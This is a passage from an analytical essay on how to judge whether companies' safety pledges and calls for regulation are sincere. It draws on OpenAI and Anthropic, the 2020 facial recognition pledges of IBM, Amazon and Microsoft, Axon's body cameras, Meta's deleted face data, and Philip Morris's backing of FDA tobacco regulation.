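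Toner, one of the report's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Altman complained to her that the report was too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic. In an email seen by the New York Times, he said the report had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company (summarised by Futurism). Toner alleges that he then lied to other directors to get her removed. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, according to The Decoder.

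The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The report was at most one cause of the dismissal. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes an interview in which Toner says the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman, and attributes the firing to years of withheld information.

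The episode shows that a reputation for safety had legal value to OpenAI while a regulator was examining it. Altman had reason to protect that reputation whether or not he cared about safety, so his anger is weak evidence either way. Toner's criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan than a competitor's would be, because she helped oversee the company she criticised. She and another former director, Tasha McCauley, later concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If they are right, a firm can send an honest signal and still act differently a few years later.

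### Supporting a law that looks inevitable

Firms also ask for laws they dislike when they expect some law to pass anyway. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) describes this happening with the Social Security Act of 1935, which created America's national old-age insurance and led to unemployment insurance in every state. A few prominent executives supported the Act, and some historians have concluded that business helped bring it about. But Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who advised the government on the plan, thought only about 5% of employers favoured anything like it, and he told employers that legislation was "inevitable".

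Robert Lund, who chaired the National Association of Manufacturers, was franker in private. In October 1934 he told a group of employers that business leaders advising the government were nearly all against unemployment insurance, but were willing "to support something which they themselves don't believe in" in the hope of making the law as bearable as possible. Hacker and Pierson call such a position a strategic preference, meaning the best result a firm thinks it can get in the circumstances. They also describe how business representatives commonly endorsed the idea of social security, then attacked the details and urged delay. A firm that endorses regulation in principle may therefore be trying to stop the only bill under consideration.

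Peter Swenson, a political scientist, argues instead that reformers designed the Act so that business would come to support it, which would mean employers' interests influenced it from the beginning. Hacker and Pierson find little evidence that the reformers intended this. In *Business and the Welfare State*, a review of such research, Paster reports that scholars still dispute how much business supported social policy and why.

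The timing of a request still matters. In the example with 200 firms, suppose that when a law is unlikely, 60% of sincere firms ask for one and only 20% of strategic firms do. A request then raises the chance of sincerity from 50% to 75%. Once everyone expects a law, perhaps 95% of both groups ask, and a request leaves the chance at 50%. By this standard, the regulatory proposals that Amodei published in September 2026 are stronger evidence of sincerity than they would have been if a law had looked certain. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that month that senior officials in the Trump administration had repeatedly dismissed the push for regulation.

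An early request can still be selfish. In 1910 the manufacturers' association sent questionnaires to 25,000 employers and found that 95% favoured automatic compensation for injured workers. Most firms were tired of expensive and unpredictable lawsuits. They wanted the law, but not necessarily out of concern for workers.

### Evidence that firms do not choose to give

Most of the evidence so far consists of things firms do in order to be seen doing them. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues for looking beyond explicit promises. Every firm would like the benefits of making a commitment without having to keep it, so asking how to make promises credible invites a contest between firms and the people who check on them. It may be more useful to ask whether a firm is trustworthy in general, and to look for signs of this in its ordinary conduct.

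Rosenstock also separates the people who write a statement from the company that issues it. A researcher who drafts safety principles may mean every word, yet the principles may be no guide to how the company will behave, because other people and pressures determine that. This matters for AI laboratories, whose leaders often come across as sincere. Knowing that Amodei believes what he writes would not be enough to predict what Anthropic will do after it sells shares to the public.

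The best signals are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot copy it. Most announcements by firms are easier to copy, like the bright colours of poisonous frogs, which harmless frogs can also have. Rosenstock recommends the philosopher Karen Jones's definition of trustworthiness, which requires someone to be competent at a task and to treat the fact that others are counting on them as a compelling reason to do it. Outsiders can look for competence quite directly, but to assess whether a firm gives that weight to others' reliance on it, they need to see how it behaves when being reliable is inconvenient.

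One example is OpenAI's agreements with departing employees, which Hetzner describes as having a clause under which former staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause should not have existed and that he was embarrassed by it. The clause gave the people who knew most about the company's safety work a financial reason not to talk about it, though it was unrelated to any safety pledge. An example that favours Anthropic is its refusal to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. A firm interested only in looking responsible could have found a less damaging way to do it.

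Such evidence becomes less reliable once firms know people are watching for it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. If investors and legislators started to judge laboratories by their exit agreements, every laboratory would soon have generous ones. Outsiders are better off using several kinds of evidence, including some that firms have not prepared for.

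Anyone judging a firm's motives also needs a way to check its claims. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, observes that developers, governments and competitors would all benefit if a developer could demonstrate that its systems pose no significant danger to third parties. Competition makes this harder. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two laboratories each have private evidence of danger and can choose whether to share it. A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down. Sharing only the most alarming evidence increases this suspicion, and a warning is most credible when the recipient is close to being able to verify it alone.

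Outside evaluators could help if people trust them. Anthropic has suggested METR, a group that tests AI models, but Olson reports that sceptics object because METR has financial and personal ties to the company. Even if METR is honest, a competitor that doubts Anthropic's word will also doubt an assessor it considers close to Anthropic.

### Five questions to ask about a firm

The table sets out what each explanation predicts about a firm's conduct. These are tendencies, and a firm with mixed motives may fit more than one column.

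| | Burdening rivals | Forestalling a law | Sincere, but unable to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the restraint cost? | Less than the firm expects to gain from its rivals' losses | Less than the law it hopes to avoid | Possibly a lot, but seldom its competitive position |
| Did it last once attention faded? | As long as it helped to win or keep the rule | Only until the threat of a law receded | Yes, unless competitors refused to match it |
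| Who bears the burden of the proposed rule? | Mainly competitors | Hardly anyone, because the rule is mild | Everyone who creates the danger, including the firm |
| Did the firm back the actual bill? | Yes, if rivals would suffer more | No, or only after weakening it | Yes, even at some cost to itself, if it thought the bill would work |
| Can outsiders check? | Yes, especially if checks are hard for rivals to afford | Preferably not | Yes, including on the firm itself |

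The two motives are hardest to tell apart in a large laboratory that is already careful. Whether it is sincere or wants to burden its rivals, it will ask for strict rules with outside checks, support the bill and keep its own restraint in place while the bill is pending. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought in September 2026 that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business. The laboratory's support for such a bill can't show which consideration mattered more. Its response to an amendment might, if the amendment spared small developers whose models posed little danger or placed the heaviest duty on the laboratory's own unreleased models. A sincere laboratory should accept either change, while one that wanted to burden its rivals would resist.

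When no law is being proposed, a firm trying to forestall one looks much like a sincere firm, because both can join a voluntary accord. A bill should help distinguish them, but a sincere firm may oppose a bill it thinks would do harm, and a forestalling firm will claim the same reason. The changes a firm proposes to the bill reveal more about its motive than its support or objections do. If a firm dislikes a safeguard, suggesting another of similar strength is better evidence of sincerity than only asking for its removal.

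A pledge that a firm abandons because its competitors are racing ahead fits all three columns. When Anthropic loosened its safety pledge in early 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A sincere laboratory in the two-laboratory game would reason this way, but a firm that had never meant to keep the pledge could say the same thing. Outsiders could learn something from whether the firm restored its pledge when the competition eased, but they may never get the chance, because in frontier AI a competitor is nearly always close behind.

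## Whether the facial recognition pauses of 2020 were kept

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their facial recognition pledges between 8 and 11 June 2020, so outsiders have had more than six years to see what the companies did next. All three have since said they kept their pledges. Whether they did depends a good deal on what they meant by "police" and "general purpose".

### Before the pledges

The companies had known about problems with the software for some time. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. IBM's program was wrong about almost 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji then tested Amazon's Rekognition and again found many more errors for darker-skinned women. A group of researchers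 responded in 2019 by asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon disputed the findings.

Detectives use facial recognition to check whether two pictures show the same person. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition on this task by comparing members of Congress with police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the user sets the threshold at which a score counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Amazon defended its technology by saying that users should set a reasonable threshold. That was fair advice on using the product, but no national law required police departments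 to follow it.

In 2018 the ACLU and nearly 100 other organisations asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to governments, and a year later they asked Microsoft and Google to do the same, according to the ACLU (2021). Some Amazon employees also asked the company to stop selling to police. Crockford and Takei, who both worked at the ACLU, write that Amazon and Microsoft refused the campaigners' requests and carried on. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud computing business, publicly defended police use of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software (CRN, *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*). On 27 May 2020, two days after a police officer killed George Floyd, Amazon's shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products.

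Microsoft had taken a different position since 2018, when it became the first big technology company to call for laws on facial recognition. It wanted rules for using the technology rather than a moratorium. *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever* (2020), a Washington Post column republished by Nation Thailand, describes this history and argues that the protests changed the politics. Privacy campaigners had been warning about surveillance for years, but people now connected the technology with police racism, which had made them angry enough to march during a pandemic.

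The research alone had not led any of the three companies to announce a pause. Public pressure probably explains much of the timing, since the software was no less accurate in June than in May, though an executive could sincerely have reconsidered after Floyd's death.

Congress may also have influenced the pauses. Democrats had just introduced the Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill that would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras (Michigan Public, 2020). IBM (2020) welcomed the bill in the same letter that announced its withdrawal. Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge". A firm would have chosen this moment for a pledge whether it hoped to forestall a strict law or to encourage Congress.

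### Three promises in four days

The announcements sounded alike, and news reports often treated them as one event. The commitments were quite different.

| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main wording** | "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" | "will not sell facial-recognition technology to police departments in the United States" |
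| **Customers affected** | Everyone | Police, with no country specified | US police departments |
| **Duration** | No end date | One year | Until there is a national law |
| **Condition for ending it** | None | None, though Amazon hoped Congress would act | The law must be "grounded in human rights" |
| **What it left out** | Software that is not "general purpose" | Groups looking for missing children or trafficking victims; Amazon's other surveillance products | Foreign police, armed forces and private companies |

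IBM's promise covered every customer but only one loosely described kind of product. Many people took it for a complete exit. Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* reported that the company would end both research and sales. Crockford and Takei, who thought IBM's announcement the most impressive of the three, described it as a promise to stop making and selling the systems altogether. IBM also said it opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. This could seriously limit what it sells, but IBM would decide which uses count as mass surveillance or racial profiling.

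Amazon's two-paragraph statement did not define "police", a term that clearly includes a city police department but less obviously the FBI or an immigration agency. The moratorium also did not apply to Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, which worked with hundreds of police forces. Ring did not offer facial recognition at the time, but police could run its video through someone else's software. An ACLU lawyer quoted in Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020) wanted Amazon to stop selling Ring too, and the campaign group Fight for the Future called the moratorium a "public relations stunt".

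Microsoft's promise was the most specific about the customer, so it did not cover selling the same software to an army, a foreign police force or a shopping centre. The Washington Post column pointed out that all that week's promises largely left out potential military, international and corporate contracts. Those contracts could be worth far more than sales to American police departments.

### What the companies gave up

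Microsoft had no sales to US police to give up. According to the column, none of the three companies was a major supplier to police. IBM gave up a small business in which independent researchers had publicly criticised its software. Amazon probably gave up the most, because police were using Rekognition, but it never published its revenue from them.

By the standards of costly signalling, the pledges were weak evidence of concern when the companies made them. They would have become stronger evidence if the companies had later turned down valuable work to keep them.

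The companies that mattered most to police were the Japanese electronics firm NEC, the French identification firm Idemia, and Clearview AI, an American startup that searches a huge collection of photographs taken from the internet. None of them joined the pause. Clearview said police used its product only after a crime, to help identify suspects. NEC argued that its technology could help correct bias and so combat racism.

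Police have had no trouble finding suppliers since. *Facial Recognition*, a page on the website of Canada's Edmonton Police Service, describes an NEC product that hundreds of law enforcement agencies worldwide use to search mugshots. NEC also supplied a 2026 trial in Western Australia of live facial recognition, which uses cameras to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026) reports 900,000 scans in three months. Idemia supplies three forces in Ontario, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*.

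Nobody keeps a complete national count of how often American police run facial recognition searches, so it is hard to say whether their use of the technology fell. The pledges probably did not reduce it much, because they left the main suppliers in place. Local laws were more likely to reduce it. By May 2021 nearly 20 American cities and towns had banned government use of the technology, and a few states had strictly limited it. But police elsewhere went on using it. In 2026 the ACLU sued in Maryland and Florida on behalf of people whom police had wrongly arrested after incorrect matches (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

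Events have been consistent with Brad Smith's warning that others would serve the market if responsible companies left it, but they are a poor test of it. Other companies were already serving most of the market before the three withdrew, so the pledges could hardly have made much difference.

### Amazon and the meaning of "police"

Amazon's one-year moratorium was due to end on 10 June 2021. On 18 May the company extended it indefinitely without giving a reason, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. Congress had still not passed a law, and campaigners were preparing to hold Amazon to account on the anniversary. Lifting the ban would have attracted a lot of criticism for the sake of a fairly small business. Still, the extension went beyond what Amazon had promised.

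The moratorium was also narrower than Amazon had announced. On 10 June 2020 the company announced a moratorium on "police use" of its facial recognition technology. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's terms of service and found no mention of a moratorium in the version from 24 June. The version from 26 June included one, but limited it to criminal investigations.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, still had the moratorium in its terms in May 2026. It applies to "police departments" that want to use Rekognition's face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations", but not to searches for missing people. Amazon's original statement had exempted organisations such as Thorn, which rescues trafficking victims. The terms exempt the purpose instead, so a police department could run a missing teenager's photograph through the software. Few people would object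 to that exemption, but the limit to criminal investigations matters more because it leaves out other police work, such as checking the identities of people at an event.

The same terms contain separate rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must tell the public how it uses the system, and it may not track a particular person for long without an independent review, except in an emergency. If every law enforcement agency were a police department, the moratorium would already forbid everything these rules regulate. Amazon may be keeping the rules for when it lifts the moratorium, or it may think that some agencies, such as the FBI, are not police departments and can use the software now.

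In January 2024, FedScoop noticed a new entry in the Justice Department's list of its AI projects. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of Project Tyr, which would adapt Amazon's Rekognition to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". An Amazon spokesman replied that the moratorium was still in force and that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". He added that Rekognition does many things besides analysing and comparing faces, and that nothing in the department's disclosure showed a violation.

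This defence is plausible, because Rekognition has separate functions for recognising objects and for analysing faces, and a customer needs permission to use each one. The FBI could therefore search a seized hard drive for pictures of guns without comparing faces. But Amazon did not tell FedScoop whether the FBI could also use the face functions, and its reply to Computer Weekly did not settle whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. The Justice Department did not answer either, and the FBI declined to comment. The FBI had been interested in face matching before, since it reportedly began a trial of Rekognition on surveillance video in 2018.

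Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future complained to FedScoop that companies "can decide the barriers of what their word means". Her complaint fits Amazon, which wrote the promise, supplied the definition two weeks later and decides who falls under it.

Charles Forrest, a former employee who sued Amazon in Britain after it dismissed him, has accused the company of breaking the promise. According to documents from the case, British police had used Rekognition to search their national database of millions of mugshots. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* describes these documents as unverified, and some of them seem to assume that anyone who uses Amazon's cloud services also uses Rekognition. Amazon first stressed, correctly, that the moratorium was not a legal obligation, and then denied the breach. The employment tribunal could rule on Forrest's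 dismissal without deciding whether the police had used Rekognition.

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition and analysis of images of Palestinians. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* says the newspaper relied on leaked documents and military sources. The documents do not connect Rekognition to any particular arrest, according to *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* from Bureau of AI, an online register of AI incidents. The moratorium covers only police use, so military uses like this one fall outside it.

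Amazon reportedly responded that it had no "visibility" into what its customers do with its services. If so, it cannot easily tell whether police departments are obeying the moratorium. It could refuse accounts to known police forces or withhold the face comparison feature from them, but it might not notice a contractor who ran searches for them.

The available evidence suggests that Amazon has kept the literal terms of its promise, and for more than five years longer than it originally said it would. Whether it has kept the promise in substance depends mostly on whether the FBI uses Rekognition to compare faces in criminal cases. If it does, Amazon could still say that it has not broken its terms, but hardly anyone who read the June 2020 announcement would have expected that use.

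### IBM and the meaning of "general purpose"

Three months after its letter to Congress, IBM went further and asked the United States to control exports of facial recognition. It distinguished between two uses. One-to-one matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. One-to-many matching compares a face with a database to find out whose it is. IBM described one-to-many systems as the kind "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses.

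On 28 June 2023 IBM signed a contract with the British government to build a system for matching fingerprints and faces. The Home Office (2023), the ministry responsible for policing and immigration, published a notice that divides the work into five stages. The early stages deal mostly with fingerprints. IBM then adds face matching for immigration, followed by passport and visa records. The final stage is "Facial matching for law enforcement". The notice listed the contract's value as £65.7 million, which the government later corrected to £54.7 million. The contract lasts five years, and the Home Office can extend it by up to three more.

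In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, produced with The Verge, Wilding reported the contract and asked IBM how it fitted with the company's 2020 letter. A spokesman said that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and did not support mass surveillance or racial profiling. He said the British platform would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from a database of fingerprints and photographs, but could not take in video, which a system would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd.

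This argument has some merit. A system built for one government department is not "general purpose" in the ordinary sense, and searching custody photographs for a suspect is less intrusive than scanning everybody in a street. In the letter, IBM's chief executive asked only for a dialogue about police use of the technology and did not oppose all of it. IBM could also point out that it promised to stop offering its own software. The Home Office notice describes a platform that runs matching software but does not identify who writes the part that compares faces.

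However, on this reading IBM gave up very little in 2020, because a company can describe almost any large government contract as custom work. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* notes that IBM used the phrase "general purpose" in its policy paper but never defined it, and that defining it now would look like changing the terms after the fact.

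IBM's own warning about one-to-many matching is a bigger problem for its defence. Police face matching caused the outcry in 2020, and IBM had identified one-to-many systems as the most dangerous kind. Three years later it agreed to supply one to police. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that no one-to-many system is compatible with human rights law. Even without going that far, one can think that IBM broke its pledge in substance, while arguably keeping to its wording.

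The contract was small for a company of IBM's size, which makes IBM's decision to take it more telling. Spread evenly over five years, £54.7 million is about £11 million a year, including the fingerprint work. IBM's pledge had been the broadest of the three and had no expiry date, but IBM gave it up, in all but name, for this contract.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's pledge has had the least eventful history. In 2023 the company told Wilding that its policy prohibited use of its face recognition service by or for state or local police in the United States. A Microsoft page for customers, still online in 2025, bans use "by or for U.S. police departments" and dates the rule to 11 June 2020.

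The words "by or for" make this rule stricter than Smith's original promise not to sell, because they also bar a private contractor from running searches on behalf of a police department. But the policy Microsoft described in 2023 mentions only state and local police, so it doesn't seem to cover federal agencies. Smith's promise didn't seem to cover them either, since people don't usually call the FBI a police department.

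Microsoft later added restrictions that it had not promised. It announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that new customers would have to apply for access to its facial recognition and that existing customers had a year to do the same. It also removed features that inferred sensitive characteristics from a face. In 2024 it tightened the rules for its Azure OpenAI service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, the rules bar police worldwide from using the service for real-time facial recognition on body cameras or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft has also said that it turned down a California police department that wanted such a system.

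The refusal is better evidence of Microsoft's motives than the pledge, because Microsoft had a customer to lose when it refused. Most of the other evidence is Microsoft's own rules, which show what it has forbidden but not how carefully it checks for violations. A police department could in principle have broken them without anyone outside finding out.

Microsoft appears to have kept its promise both to the letter and in substance, within the limits that Smith set. Keeping it was easy, because breaking it would have meant winning police customers from NEC and Idemia while explaining the change of mind to campaigners.

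### The law that did not come

The House of Representatives passed the police reform bill of June 2020, but it stalled in the Senate. Washington State had already passed its own facial recognition law, sponsored by a state senator who worked at Microsoft, but Microsoft was waiting for a national one.

On 25 September 2026 five members of Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems, which identify people by physical features such as face or voice. It would also make some federal grants to states conditional on their passing similar bans. Congress could still authorise particular systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). All five sponsors were on the political left, and IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb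 federal use of facial recognition* (2026) lists no Republican among them. Earlier versions had failed, and by the end of 2026 the country still had no national law governing police use of facial recognition.

Smith presumably expected a law that allowed police to use the technology under rules. If Congress instead passed the bill, with its near-total ban, that would arguably satisfy Microsoft's condition and free the company to sell the technology, though few American agencies could buy it.

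A firm that restricts its product only to forestall legislation should drop the restriction once the threat recedes. By the mid-2020s Congress was not close to restricting police facial recognition, yet Amazon and Microsoft kept their rules. This is only weak evidence that they had another motive, because neither company gave up much by keeping the rules. Local bans could also have spread if the two companies had returned to the market, and campaigners were watching for that during much of this period.

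### Axon's return to face matching

Axon, which makes the Taser and dominates the American market for police body cameras, stepped back from facial recognition a year before the three larger companies. In 2019 its ethics board, a group of outside advisers, concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted the finding. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes him as saying that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technical limitations.

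Axon did not promise to avoid facial recognition permanently, and it continued to study the technology in its laboratory. The pause was still in effect in 2022, when the chair of the company's advisory board, Barry Friedman, and seven other members resigned over its plans for a drone that carried a Taser.

On 3 December 2025 police in Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras that can recognise faces, with up to 50 officers wearing them. The system compared people near an officer with 6,341 people whom police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and with a separate list of 724 people wanted on serious charges. Officers did not learn about matches during the trial, because staff analysed the results later. According to the Associated Press, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate.

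He may be right, since a pause that depends on reliability ought to end when the technology becomes reliable. But Axon had not published the tests that would let outsiders judge, and Friedman said he wanted to see them. The company acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still make facial recognition less accurate for darker-skinned people, which was one of the main original concerns about it. An outside board had assessed the evidence in 2019, but by 2025 Axon was deciding largely for itself whether the problem was solved.

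Axon also chose to run the trial in Canada. A return to facial recognition would probably have attracted more opposition in the United States. Outside checks were not obviously stronger in Canada. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy risk assessment on 2 December, the day before the cameras went live. She said the police needed her approval first, and they said a trial did not require it, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

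In April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) reported that a "critical fault" had put the system out of action and that the trial might be extended. It also named the supplier of the face matching software, Corsight AI, which Axon had declined to identify in December. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told CBC that this was probably the riskiest police surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

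Axon kept to the letter of its 2019 decision, because the decision was explicitly about the technology at the time. It also stayed out of facial recognition for six years, longer than Amazon originally promised. It is harder to judge whether Axon kept to the spirit of the decision, because Axon itself holds the evidence that would settle this.

Competition does not obviously excuse Axon's return to facial recognition. Its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it could also build the technology into its body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. Motorola did not rule out doing so later, and if it does, it will be able to say that Axon moved first.

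### Facebook's deleted faces

Facebook retreated from facial recognition in 2021, but its decision had little to do with police. For years it had recognised people in the photographs that users uploaded and suggested their names. In November its parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut this system down and delete the stored face data of more than a billion people.

Amazon could lift its moratorium quickly by changing its terms, but Meta had deleted its facial recognition data and would have to collect it again. In terms of costly signaling, the deletion was a sunk cost. It also reduced Meta's legal risk. Earlier that year, a judge had approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and users in Illinois, where people can sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent.

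In 2021, Meta left open the possibility of using facial recognition again, saying it could still be valuable for verifying people's identities and preventing fraud. In October 2024 it began testing the technology for those purposes, comparing faces in suspicious advertisements with pictures of the celebrities they appeared to show, and checking video selfies from users who had lost access to their accounts. Meta kept to what it had announced, since it did not restore the old system for naming people in photographs. But many people who remembered the headlines probably thought Facebook had given up facial recognition altogether.

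Meta's legal costs continued after the shutdown, and in July 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its earlier use of face data. Unlike the companies that sold facial recognition to police, Meta had collected face data in states where a law already applied, and deleting the data did not cancel what it might owe.

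## Whether firms supported binding rules once they were drafted

A firm that wants a rule should back a workable bill, even if it would have written the bill somewhat differently. If a firm calls for regulation in public but weakens the bill in private, it probably wanted something else. Outsiders seldom see what firms do in private, but the American tobacco companies had to release their internal papers under a 1998 settlement with 46 states.

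### Philip Morris asks for regulation

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company and the maker of Marlboro, sued along with four other manufacturers. In March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed with them that Congress had never given the FDA that authority. Soon afterwards, Philip Morris began to say publicly that it supported tobacco regulation. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone used about 3,000 of the company's documents to work out why.

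Philip Morris tested explanations for its support of FDA regulation in twelve focus groups. Participants found business benefits more believable than moral reasons, so the company told the public that it wanted stable and predictable rules. In March 2001, Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, gave the board a broader reason, saying that regulation would help people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. A poll that month suggested he was right. The share of adults who viewed the company unfavourably fell from 50% to 35% after they learned that it supported FDA regulation.

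The company also thought some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would pass a milder law than a later Democratic one. Its law firm drafted model bills, and it gave members of Congress wording to use. When Senator Bill Frist's staff planned to repeal a 1965 provision that shielded tobacco companies from some state rules and lawsuits, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do "everything in our power to kill this bill".

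By 2001 Philip Morris was supporting a bill by Frist and a narrower one by Representative Tom Davis, but it tried to hide its support. Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill, while its public relations firm appears to have drafted Davis's talking points and a letter asking his colleagues to join him. The company publicly called rival manufacturers obstructionists for opposing the bills, but one of its lawyers told a congressman that their opposition was helpful because it kept the effort from looking pro-tobacco.

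Philip Morris continued its support when Congress then wrote a much stronger law, even though all this suggests the company wanted good publicity and a weak law.

| | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act said |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on packs | Text only, covering 25% of the pack | Larger warnings, with pictures |
| Words such as "light" | Companies may keep using them | Banned |
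| Cigarettes sold as less risky | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |
| Nicotine | The FDA may not eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |

Philip Morris endorsed an early version of this stronger bill in 2004, together with several leading health groups. McDaniel and Malone thought the company probably knew that House and Senate negotiators would drop the provisions, as they did. That suspicion was reasonable in 2005 but looks weaker now, because Philip Morris still backed the legislation in June 2009, when the House passed it by 307 votes to 97 and the Senate by 79 to 17. President Obama presented the law as a step in a long fight against tobacco companies. A spokesman for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, objected that "we supported this", according to The Washington Times (2009).

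### What Philip Morris gained and what the law did

Philip Morris had about half of the American cigarette market in 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), the other large manufacturers accepted FDA regulation in principle but opposed the bill because they feared that tight limits on marketing would entrench Philip Morris. Smokers already know the leading brand, so a ban on most advertising hurts its challengers more. The bill also required FDA approval for any new product that was not substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which protected existing brands. CSP Daily News reported one competitor's warning of "an industry monopoly". Citigroup analyst Adam Spielman expected the law to raise profits mainly by reducing competition from small discount manufacturers.

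R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and four other businesses sued over the Act within months. The U.S. government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009) does not name Philip Morris as a plaintiff.

The internal papers give less support than one might expect to the idea that the company wanted to raise its rivals' costs, though the case appears to fit that explanation well. McDaniel and Malone concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. It also hoped for an advantage in court, and cited its support for regulation when the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering. However, most of the papers date from 2000 and 2001, and the company's reasons may have changed by 2004, when it accepted the stricter bill. The archive held no papers from that year.

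The law did some good by banning flavoured cigarettes other than menthol. In *Influence of the Flavored Cigarette Ban on Adolescent Tobacco Use*, Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko (2017) used surveys of 197,834 school pupils from 1999 to 2013 and associated the ban with a 17% fall in the probability that a pupil smoked cigarettes. Some young smokers switched to flavours that were still legal, with their use of menthol cigarettes rising by 45% and of cigars by 34%. Allowing for this, the researchers found that the probability of using any tobacco fell by 6%.

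A later George Mason University study reported a 43% drop in smoking among people aged 12 to 17, according to *Ban of Flavored Cigarettes Resulted in Large Drop in Teen Smoking*. Youth smoking was already falling, so the ban may not have caused the whole drop, though the researchers found no similar drop among older adults.

The picture warnings have still not appeared. Rob Califf, a former head of the FDA, complains in *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026) that 140 countries require them while the tobacco industry has used lawsuits to keep them off American packs. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a further delay. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that the court thought the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by writing eleven warnings when the Act specified nine.

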